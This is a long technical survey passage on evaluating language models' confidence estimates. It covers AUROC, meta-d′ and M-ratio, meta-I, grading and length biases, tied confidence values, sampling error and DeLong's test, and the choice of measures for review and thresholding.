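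Evidence for privileged access is stronger when models predict their behaviour instead of their correctness. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its later behaviour more than explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. A model could have privileged access to what it will say without knowing whether the answer is true.

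### When the source of the signal doesn't matter

A system that filters answers may only need a confidence signal that predicts correctness, regardless of how that signal is produced. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) make this argument about risk management. For example, when at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, Xiao and colleagues' general model allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama 3 70B's own token-based confidence.

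This reply is sound as long as the questions in use resemble those in the test. In the example of easy and hard questions, accepting only answers with confidence above 0.5 raises accuracy from 60% to 90% by rejecting the whole hard set. A team that used the model only for hard questions would gain nothing from a confidence threshold, because any threshold would accept either every answer, at 30% accuracy, or none. The team could have discovered this beforehand by measuring AUROC within the hard set.

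A signal based on general patterns can still carry over to new material. Xiao and colleagues trained their general model on MMLU and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA. The general model's AUROC was 0.896, about the same as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.895). Its calibration was worse (an ECE of 0.105 versus 0.023) until they recalibrated it with a small sample of TriviaQA answers.

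### Correcting for performance on the task

Psychologists have long dealt with a related problem. A person who is better at a task (type 1 performance) usually has a higher type-2 AUROC, even if they are no better at judging their own answers.

Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. Each sentence produces some internal evidence, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is higher on average for written sentences. The observer answers "written" when the evidence is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further it lies from the cut-off. The distance between the two averages is **d′** (d-prime), which can be calculated from the answers:

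$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the observer calls written, and the false alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that the observer calls written. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of 2.

This model also gives the AUROC of an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. If the observer has no bias towards either option, the values are as follows.

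| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers judge their answers as well as their evidence allows, and the differences in AUROC come entirely from the task. A similar effect may explain part of the link between accuracy and AUROC that Plaut and colleagues found across 15 chat models.

To correct for this, psychologists use **meta-d′**, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the **M-ratio**, a measure of *metacognitive efficiency*. For example, if an unbiased model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence is as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the evidence behind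 the answers. A lower ratio means confidence loses some of that evidence, and a higher ratio means it contains information the answers didn't use.

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence was spoken or written, and whether a sentence was missing the word "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, in 10,000 or 20,000 trials for each combination of model and task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so confidence was always less informative than the evidence allowed.

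AUROC and the M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions about models on the same task, but not across tasks. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed across the three tasks while the M-ratio did not differ significantly, and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Mistral on spoken and written sentences had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative texts. Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They also note recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of task performance.

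The M-ratio doesn't solve the pooling problem. Suppose a model answers two equal-sized sets of two-option questions without favouring either option. It gets 90% of one set right with constant high confidence and 60% of the other right with constant low confidence, so its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which gives a d′ of 1.35. It has high confidence in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and an ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.72 to produce that pattern. The M-ratio is therefore about 1.3, above the ideal observer's value of 1, only because confidence reflects which set each question came from.

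### Open questions and meta-I

Meta-d′ requires a task with two possible responses. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has more than two, so researchers can't compute d′, the denominator of the ratio meta-d′/d′. They can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two responses instead, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows why the resulting ratio is misleading. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. The remaining variation mostly reflects differences in the spread of confidence.

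Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the work but has since withdrawn those results. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) builds on that use of the ratio with TriviaQA, so the same objection applies to it.

The current version uses a measure based on information theory. The entropy of correctness, H, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees its confidence. The mutual information, I, is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the confidence. Peter Dayan introduced this quantity as **meta-I**, and Cacioli divides it by the entropy:

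$$\text{normalised meta-I} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if confidence completely determines correctness. It doesn't require normal distributions or a fixed number of options.

Cacioli tested four open models at seven sampling temperatures on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.

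| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised meta-I | Slope of transformed ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 1.01 |

Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by meta-I. After Cacioli corrected errors in the automatic grading, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. Four models are too few for either figure to support a general rule.

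Meta-I also predicted how much each model would gain from answering only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the base version of Llama 3 but only 17.4 points for Gemma 2. AUROC would have predicted the same order, because it ranked the four models as meta-I did on both question sets.

Meta-I doesn't replace the M-ratio, because dividing by the entropy adjusts for the base rate of correctness but not for the quality of the evidence behind the answers. Meta-I also has the same problem with pooling. In the example at the start of this section, normalised meta-I is 0 within each set but 0.30 for the pooled answers, which equals the best result in the table.

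Reporting results by subject shows some of this variation. For Gemma 2, normalised meta-I ranged from 0.079 on science and technology to 0.275 on popular culture. Its overall figure of 0.151 therefore makes its confidence seem about twice as informative on science and technology questions as it was. All four models scored lowest on that subject.

### The slope of the transformed ROC curve

The last column of the table describes the shape of the ROC curve. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the true positive rate and the false positive rate turns the curve into a straight line if confidence is normally distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones. The line's slope is the standard deviation of the wrong answers' confidence divided by that of the correct answers. A slope of 1 means confidence is equally spread out in the two groups, as the equal-variance model in the previous section assumes.

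The lines fitted Cacioli's data closely, but their slopes differed between models. Confidence varied more among correct answers for Mistral and more among wrong answers for the base version of Llama 3. Ranking the models by slope gave the same order on Natural Questions.

Two models with the same AUROC can therefore perform differently at a given threshold. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.80, but one has a slope of 0.78 and the other a slope of 1.18. At a strict threshold that lets through 5% of the wrong answers, the lower-slope model keeps 41% of its correct answers and the higher-slope model keeps 26%. At a lenient threshold that lets through half of the wrong answers, the lower-slope model keeps 86% and the higher-slope model keeps 90%.

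### Training a model to report what it knows

If confidence reflects self-knowledge, training might improve that confidence without making the model better at the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tested this with ESMA, the method that brought AUROC to about 0.75 for small Qwen models. ESMA makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, answers yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It gets one point if its trivia answer is correct and one if its yes or no matches whether that answer was correct. ESMA then shifts the original weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeats the process.

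The study's main measure is the *type-2 d′*, which applies the d′ formula to these yes-or-no reports. A hit is a "yes" on a question the model gets right, and a false alarm is a "yes" on one it gets wrong. Unlike the M-ratio, type-2 d′ doesn't correct for performance on the task. Under the equal-variance model, a type-2 d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, so the two measures give much the same information.

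For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%, so better answers can't explain the improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the type-2 d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, but accuracy also rose, from 35.7% to 51.2%, which makes the result harder to interpret. Three commercial models without this training had values of 0.94 (GPT 5.2), 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

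To test whether the model had learned only to recognise hard trivia questions, the researchers first taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events, using half of a set of question-and-answer pairs. They then applied ESMA with ordinary trivia. On the questions about invented events, the type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed near 51%. General knowledge of which topics are obscure couldn't have helped, because the events didn't exist.

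The researchers conclude that the model isn't relying on familiarity, but their design may not rule this out. If the test included both halves of the set, as the accuracy of about 51% suggests, the model could have said yes to the questions it remembered from training. That would still be information about the model itself, since an observer who hadn't seen the training data couldn't tell which half the model had learned. A second model that wasn't trained on the invented facts could be asked to predict the same results, which would show how much of the 0.65 depends on privileged access.

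## How do grading, tied scores and small samples affect the figure?

Random grading errors usually pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and so do tied scores, which are common because confidences often repeat the same few numbers. Grading errors that share a cause with the confidence signal can raise it. A small sample, sometimes with only a handful of wrong answers, can move it either way.

### Random grading errors

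Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. If a grader gives a random 5% of the answers the wrong grade, the measured AUROC falls to 0.77. Some pairs graded as one correct and one wrong answer now contain two correct answers or two wrong ones, and confidence is equally likely to rank either answer higher. In a few other pairs, both grades are wrong, so a correct ranking is counted as incorrect and vice versa.

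Let θ be the share of truly correct answers among those the grader marks correct, and θ′ the share among those it marks wrong. If the errors are random, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\theta - \theta')\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states an equivalent relation and credits it to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). In the example, θ is 0.95 and θ′ is 0.05, so the distance from 0.5 shrinks by a tenth.

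Random grading errors lower the AUROC more for an accurate model. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader misjudges a random 5%, it marks 45 correct answers and 95 incorrect ones as wrong. Almost a third of the answers marked wrong are then correct, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.70. At 99% accuracy, even a 1% error rate would make half of the answers marked wrong correct, and the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

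*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, A(1 − 2e) + e, where e is the share of wrong grades. It agrees with the general relation when half the answers are right. At 90% accuracy it would still give 0.77, which understates how much the wrong grades lower the AUROC.

Random grading errors shrink the AUROC of every confidence signal toward 0.5 by the same factor when the signals are tested on the same graded answers. This doesn't favour any signal, but it makes real differences between them harder to detect. The errors also distort comparisons between models. Two models with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to differ by 0.07 if one were right half the time and the other 90% of the time.

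### Grading errors that depend on answer length

Many studies grade answers by their overlap with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its F1 version penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one word out of six matches and the score is 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong with a cut-off of 0.3.

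The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so a long correct answer can both get a low confidence and be wrongly marked incorrect. The low confidence then appears to have correctly predicted an error.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are correct. Its confidence is high for short answers and low for long ones, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60.

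Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether this happens in practice. They combined eight confidence signals with seven graders on four question sets and four models. The signals included sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens), several kinds of entropy, and trained probes. Answer length served as a baseline signal. The graders ranged from word overlap and text similarity to language models that judge the answer.

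Changing only the grader changed both the AUROCs and the ranking of the signals. Answer length did about as well as the real signals under the word-overlap and similarity graders, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Sequence probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length in tokens. The correlation between ROUGE-L F1 grades and length was between −0.5 and −0.7, depending on the cut-off, while for the language-model judge it was about zero. The output of a probe trained on ROUGE-L grades had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with 0.0 for a probe trained on a language model's grades. Biased grades can therefore affect a trained signal as well as its evaluation.

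To find out which grader to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between the people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between the people and the language-model judge. Between the people and ROUGE-L F1, it was about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3 and zero with a cut-off of 0.5.

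*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the AUROC of individual signals differs between grading with ROUGE-L, at a cut-off of 0.3, and grading with GPT-4o-mini. The largest changes were for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open.

| Signal | AUROC with ROUGE-L grades | AUROC with the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
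| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Effective rank, EigenScore and LogDet are computed from the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The paper describes the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower figure, and the fall is 31% of the ROUGE-L figure.

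ROUGE-L did not always inflate the AUROC. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. Showing the models five example answers narrowed many of the gaps between the two grading methods, probably because the models then wrote answers in the same short format as the references.

Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L when they introduced semantic entropy, so their AUROCs may differ from what a better grader would give. Semantic entropy's lead over other signals is less doubtful, since its AUROC fell less than most of theirs in these results.

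### Better grades

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but only after checking them against human grades on the task in question. They suggest that vocabulary or writing style could bias both a judge's grade and a model's verbalised confidence, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a signal's ranking can depend on the choice of grader. For each of 14 signals, they picked the grader that most improved its ranking. Perplexity was then among the top three in 44% of the comparisons, up from 12.5% with their reference grades. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. A researcher could unintentionally produce such gains by trying several graders and keeping the one that gives the clearest result.

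The most direct of several proposed remedies is to have several language models grade the answers, using several prompts, and average the AUROCs computed from each set of grades. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four graders roughly halved it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the graders make.

Another remedy is to use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as writing code or solving maths problems. This avoids most grading error, but the results may not carry over to factual questions. The paper also suggests testing whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar or deliberately corrupted inputs. That test needs no grades, but it doesn't measure whether confidence tracks correctness. Finally, the paper combines results across tasks with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings rank the signals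 but don't show how well even the best one separates correct from wrong answers.

### Confidence that takes only a few values

Verbalised confidence usually comes in round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight values across the whole test set: 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. On three other classification tasks, it used 11 or 12 values.

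Larger commercial models also reuse a few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Of the 101 whole numbers on the scale, the models used between 15 and 28. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show that repeated confidence values can change a test's results through *interpolation*, the rule for joining the points on a curve. They studied the accuracy-rejection curve, on which AURAC is based. If several answers share a confidence of 95%, a threshold must keep or reject them all together, so the curve has a point on each side of that group and none in between. *Linear* interpolation joins these points with a sloping line. *Stepwise* interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next possible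 threshold.

By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer has been rejected, and linear interpolation to this point can distort the area most. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states the same confidence. Stepwise interpolation gives an area of 0.70. Linear interpolation draws a line from 70% to 100% and gives 0.85, although the confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

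The AUROCs below are averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B. "Two guesses" means the model stated a confidence for each of its two most likely answers, and the higher confidence counted.

| Signal | Linear interpolation | Stepwise interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Verbalised confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
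| Verbalised confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Sample agreement fell from first place to last, while token probability stayed the same because it has almost no ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation for these curves.

The recommendation of stepwise interpolation should not extend to ROC curves. Merdjanovska and colleagues state that stepwise interpolation is the default for AUROC, but Gneiting and Walz define the ROC curve by linear interpolation, and Hanley and McNeil also use straight lines. A user who accepts a random half of a tied group accepts, on average, half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. This result is the midpoint of the straight line. The same justification does not hold for the sloping lines on an accuracy-rejection curve.

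Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines also makes each tie count as half. In the ten-answer example, this gives an AUROC of 0.6875. A stepwise curve would give 0.625 if it counted the three ties as losses, or 0.75 if it counted them as wins. Giving every answer the same confidence is a simple way to check any software, since the AUROC should then be 0.5.

Ties do not inflate the AUROC of sample agreement when they are counted properly. In the same experiment, sample agreement had an average AUROC of 0.573, the lowest of the five signals, compared with 0.661 for verbalised confidence and 0.623 for token probability.

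Ties limit the highest possible AUROC. If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones have a confidence of 95%, a quarter of the pairs are tied and the AUROC can't exceed 0.875. Even so, Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so a few distinct confidence values can be enough to separate many of the errors from the correct answers.

The AUROC of 0.79 they report for Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to reconcile with its other results. The model stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, while its overall accuracy was 78%. On a single set of answers with those results, the AUROC could be at most 0.57. All the figures are averages over three question sets, which could produce some discrepancy, but one this large would require very unusual results.

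### Getting finer confidences

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer confidence values from the model's token probabilities. A model that writes "95" also gives some probability to other digits, so they replace each digit with the average of all ten digits, weighted by probability. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630.

The average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so ties had hidden little information about the ranking. The practical benefit was having more thresholds to choose from. With the original confidences, rejecting 23.6% of the film-review answers gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7%. With the finer scores, rejecting 28.1% gave 98% accuracy. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

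Dai and Wang found that asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20, rather than from 0 to 100, raised the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, they calculated both parts of the ratio from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio on open questions applies. The result is weak evidence that shorter scales improve discrimination, but it is a reason to test them.

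### Sampling error

Even with perfect grades and no ties, an AUROC from a finite set of questions is only an estimate. Its *standard error* is roughly how far it would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. Hanley and McNeil give the formula

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

where n₁ is the number of correct answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones. Q₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. Q₂ is the probability that one random correct answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. These terms are necessary because the pairs are not independent. One wrong answer with very high confidence spoils its pairs with many correct answers at once.

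Q₁ and Q₂ can be counted from the data. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the AUROC alone, by assuming that confidence follows an exponential distribution in each group:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2 - A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1 + A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 49 \times 0.0375 + 49 \times 0.0804}{2{,}500}} \approx 0.049.$$

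An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 0.65 to 0.85.

A model with 95% accuracy on 200 questions gives twice as many answers, but the standard error rises to about 0.065 because only ten are wrong. The interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88, which covers both a weak signal and a good one. Precision depends mostly on the number of answers of the rarer kind, so adding another hundred correct answers would help very little.

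When the groups are this uneven, the exponential assumption also affects the standard error. It treats the two groups differently, so swapping their roles in the formula changes the result from 0.065 to 0.091. Assuming instead that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance in both groups gives about 0.078. With 50 answers in each group, all three calculations give about 0.05.

The formula is also less suitable for AUROCs close to 1, where estimates are skewed towards 0.5 and a symmetric interval can extend above 1. In the trivia comparison described earlier, DeepSeek's verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 with nine wrong answers. The formula gives a standard error of 0.02 or 0.05, depending on whether correct or wrong answers are treated as the positive class. Chance could therefore easily produce the lead of 0.036 over P(True).

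More questions reduce the standard error of the AUROC, but they don't correct biased grades. If the grader is biased by answer length, even a very large test gives a precise but inaccurate AUROC.

### Comparing two signals on the same questions

Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 takes 176 correct and 176 wrong answers for each confidence signal, if each signal has its own set of questions. That gives an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A model with 95% accuracy would need about 3,500 questions to produce 176 errors.

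Testing both signals on the same answers is usually much more efficient. An unusually hard set of answers tends to lower both AUROCs together, so their difference varies less than either one does. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)}.$$

Suppose two AUROCs differ by 0.07 and each has a standard error of 0.05. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.071, so the difference would be about one standard error from zero. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.032, and the difference would be 2.2 standard errors from zero. According to the paper on the statistical package *pROC*, a small difference can be significant when the two ROC curves are strongly correlated, while a larger one may not be significant in a small sample.

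**DeLong's test** estimates the covariance from the data, with no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It scores each correct answer by the share of wrong answers it outranks, and each wrong answer by the share of correct answers that outrank it, counting ties as half. The average score in either group is the AUROC. To get the variance of the AUROC, the test divides the variance of each group's scores by the group's size and adds the two results.

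In the ten-answer example, the six correct answers score 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25. The four wrong ones score 0.167, 0.75, 0.833 and 1. The variances are 0.055 and 0.131, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.055}{6} + \frac{0.131}{4}} \approx 0.20.$$

An AUROC of 0.6875 with this standard error is compatible with almost any level of discrimination, including none.

To compare two signals, the test scores every answer under both and calculates the covariance between the two sets of scores. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

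*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses that the test requires the models producing the scores to be fixed beforehand, and the test cases to be independent of the training data and of each other. For language models, a probe must therefore be trained on different questions from the ones used to test it, and ten sampled answers to one question don't count as ten independent cases.

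The ordinary test for comparing two signals requires both to refer to the same graded answers. If one signal is for a model's first answer and the other is for the majority answer among ten samples, the grades will differ on some questions and the test doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a comparison between two language models. A *paired bootstrap* can handle both cases. It draws questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's signals and grades together, and recalculates the difference in AUROC, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences is a 95% confidence interval.

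### Rewording the prompt

These standard errors estimate how much the AUROC would vary with a different set of questions, but not with a different prompt. A different prompt can change the confidences even if the answers and grades stay the same.

Kim and Kang's comparison of two prompts isolates this effect. They kept each answer, its grade and its verbalised confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt used to calculate the answer's token probability. On average, token probability ranked answers worse than verbalised confidence when calculated after the bare question, but better when calculated after the prompt that had produced the answers. The 95% bootstrap intervals supported a change in which measure ranked answers better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

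Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short answer, which was enough to put token probability slightly ahead. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made almost no difference. When asked a plain question, the model may begin with a full sentence, so a correct one-word answer can get a low probability because of its format. Measuring token probabilities after the same prompt that produced the answers avoids much of this problem.

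In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording a prompt changes a model's confidence, using ten confidence methods and 11 models. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, kept only the cases where the answer had the same meaning, and calculated the standard deviation of the confidences for each question. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation. For verbalised confidence, the score was 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer, a typical shift of about 1 percentage point, and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence, a typical shift of about 9 points.

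A high robustness score doesn't guarantee a stable AUROC. If most of a model's confidences lie between 90% and 95%, shifts of 1 or 2 points can reorder many answers. A constant confidence would be perfectly robust but have an AUROC of 0.5. Across models and methods, robustness and AUROC had a negative rank correlation (Kendall's tau of −0.33), so the most stable signal could be poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

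The tone of a prompt can also matter. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the model's internal probabilities. Telling models to make their stated confidence reflect those probabilities had no significant effect on the stated confidence or the correlation. Raising every confidence by the same amount would have left the correlation unchanged, so the cues must have affected some answers more than others. The experiment doesn't show whether the new ranking of answers by confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

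Del and colleagues asked for confidence in six ways in mathematics, and the resulting AUROCs spanned 0.062, which is more than the standard error with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. A study can try several wordings and report the spread of AUROCs alongside the confidence interval. A researcher who wants to use only the best wording should choose it on separate questions, because the highest of six AUROCs on the test questions will tend to be too high.

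## Which measure should be reported for which use?

The right measure depends on how the confidence will be used. AUROC suits a reviewer who only needs to know which answers to check first. A system that accepts answers above a fixed threshold needs the error rate at that threshold, which AUROC doesn't determine. If the confidence enters a decision as a probability, its scale also matters, so researchers should report calibration and a proper scoring rule.

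### Sorting answers for review

Suppose a reviewer looks for errors by reading a model's answers from the lowest confidence upwards. If the AUROC is A, the reviewer will on average read a share 1 − A of the correct answers before reaching a randomly chosen error. At an AUROC of 0.90, that is a tenth of the correct answers, compared with half if the order were random. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers generally prefer measures of this kind because they don't require a separate cut-off for each method.

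When errors are rare, even a tenth of the correct answers is a lot to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the AUROC is 0.90, and confidence is normally distributed with equal variance among right and wrong answers. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers has to read about 1,720 to find 80 of the errors, and fewer than 5% of the answers read are wrong.

The *precision-recall curve* shows this workload directly. Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer has found, and precision is the share of the answers read that were errors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the area under this curve (AUPRC) as preferable to AUROC on imbalanced data. The chance level of AUPRC is the error rate, which is 0.01 in this example. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that joining the points with straight lines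 can inflate the area. For a constant score, that method would give 0.505 here instead of 0.01.

The micro-AUROC is the relevant figure for a reviewer who wants to find the faulty parts of one long answer, because it compares only parts of the same answer. The macro-AUROC compares parts from all the answers together, so it also rises when a model is more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use these terms in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, which tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program can check every entry. For individual entries, many models had a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was little help in finding the wrong entries.

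### Accepting answers above a threshold

Two signals can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the threshold in use. For example, one signal might give high confidence to only a few answers, all of them correct, while another gives high confidence to every correct answer but also to some wrong ones.

| Signal | Right, high confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, low confidence |
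|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 420 | 0 | 280 | 300 |
| Broad | 700 | 120 | 0 | 180 |

The narrow signal's ROC curve runs up the left edge to a true positive rate of 0.6, then straight to the top-right corner. The broad signal's curve runs straight from the origin to the top edge at a false positive rate of 0.4, then along the top. With both signals, the correct answer has higher confidence in 60% of correct-wrong pairs and ties in the other 40%, so both AUROCs are 0.80.

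If a system accepts only high-confidence answers, it accepts 420 with the narrow signal, all correct, and 820 with the broad signal, of which 14.6% are wrong. A team that can't tolerate errors should therefore choose the narrow signal. But if a team must answer 82% of the questions, it should choose the broad one, because with the narrow signal it would have to add 400 low-confidence answers at random, and about 25% of its answers would be wrong.

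When a system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, a paper should report the error rate among those answers and the *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers. It should also explain how the researchers chose the threshold, because a threshold that worked on one dataset can fail on another.

In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested that problem with 11 systems that score whether a generated text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, he set the threshold using the other eight. On a dataset of summaries, BARTScore had an AUROC of 0.735 but classified only 22% of the texts correctly, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The system with the highest average AUROC (0.815) ranked second in average accuracy, behind one with an AUROC of 0.807.

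Opitz also points to a dataset where the word-overlap score BLEU came last on AUROC, at 0.493, but second on accuracy, at 89.8%. This is weak evidence against AUROC, because three other systems had exactly the same accuracy. All four had probably put every text in the larger class, which would make accuracy the misleading measure.

### Accuracy-rejection curves and the prediction rejection ratio

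The accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, for every threshold a system could use. It shows, for example, how accurate the system would be if it declined to answer 20% of the questions.

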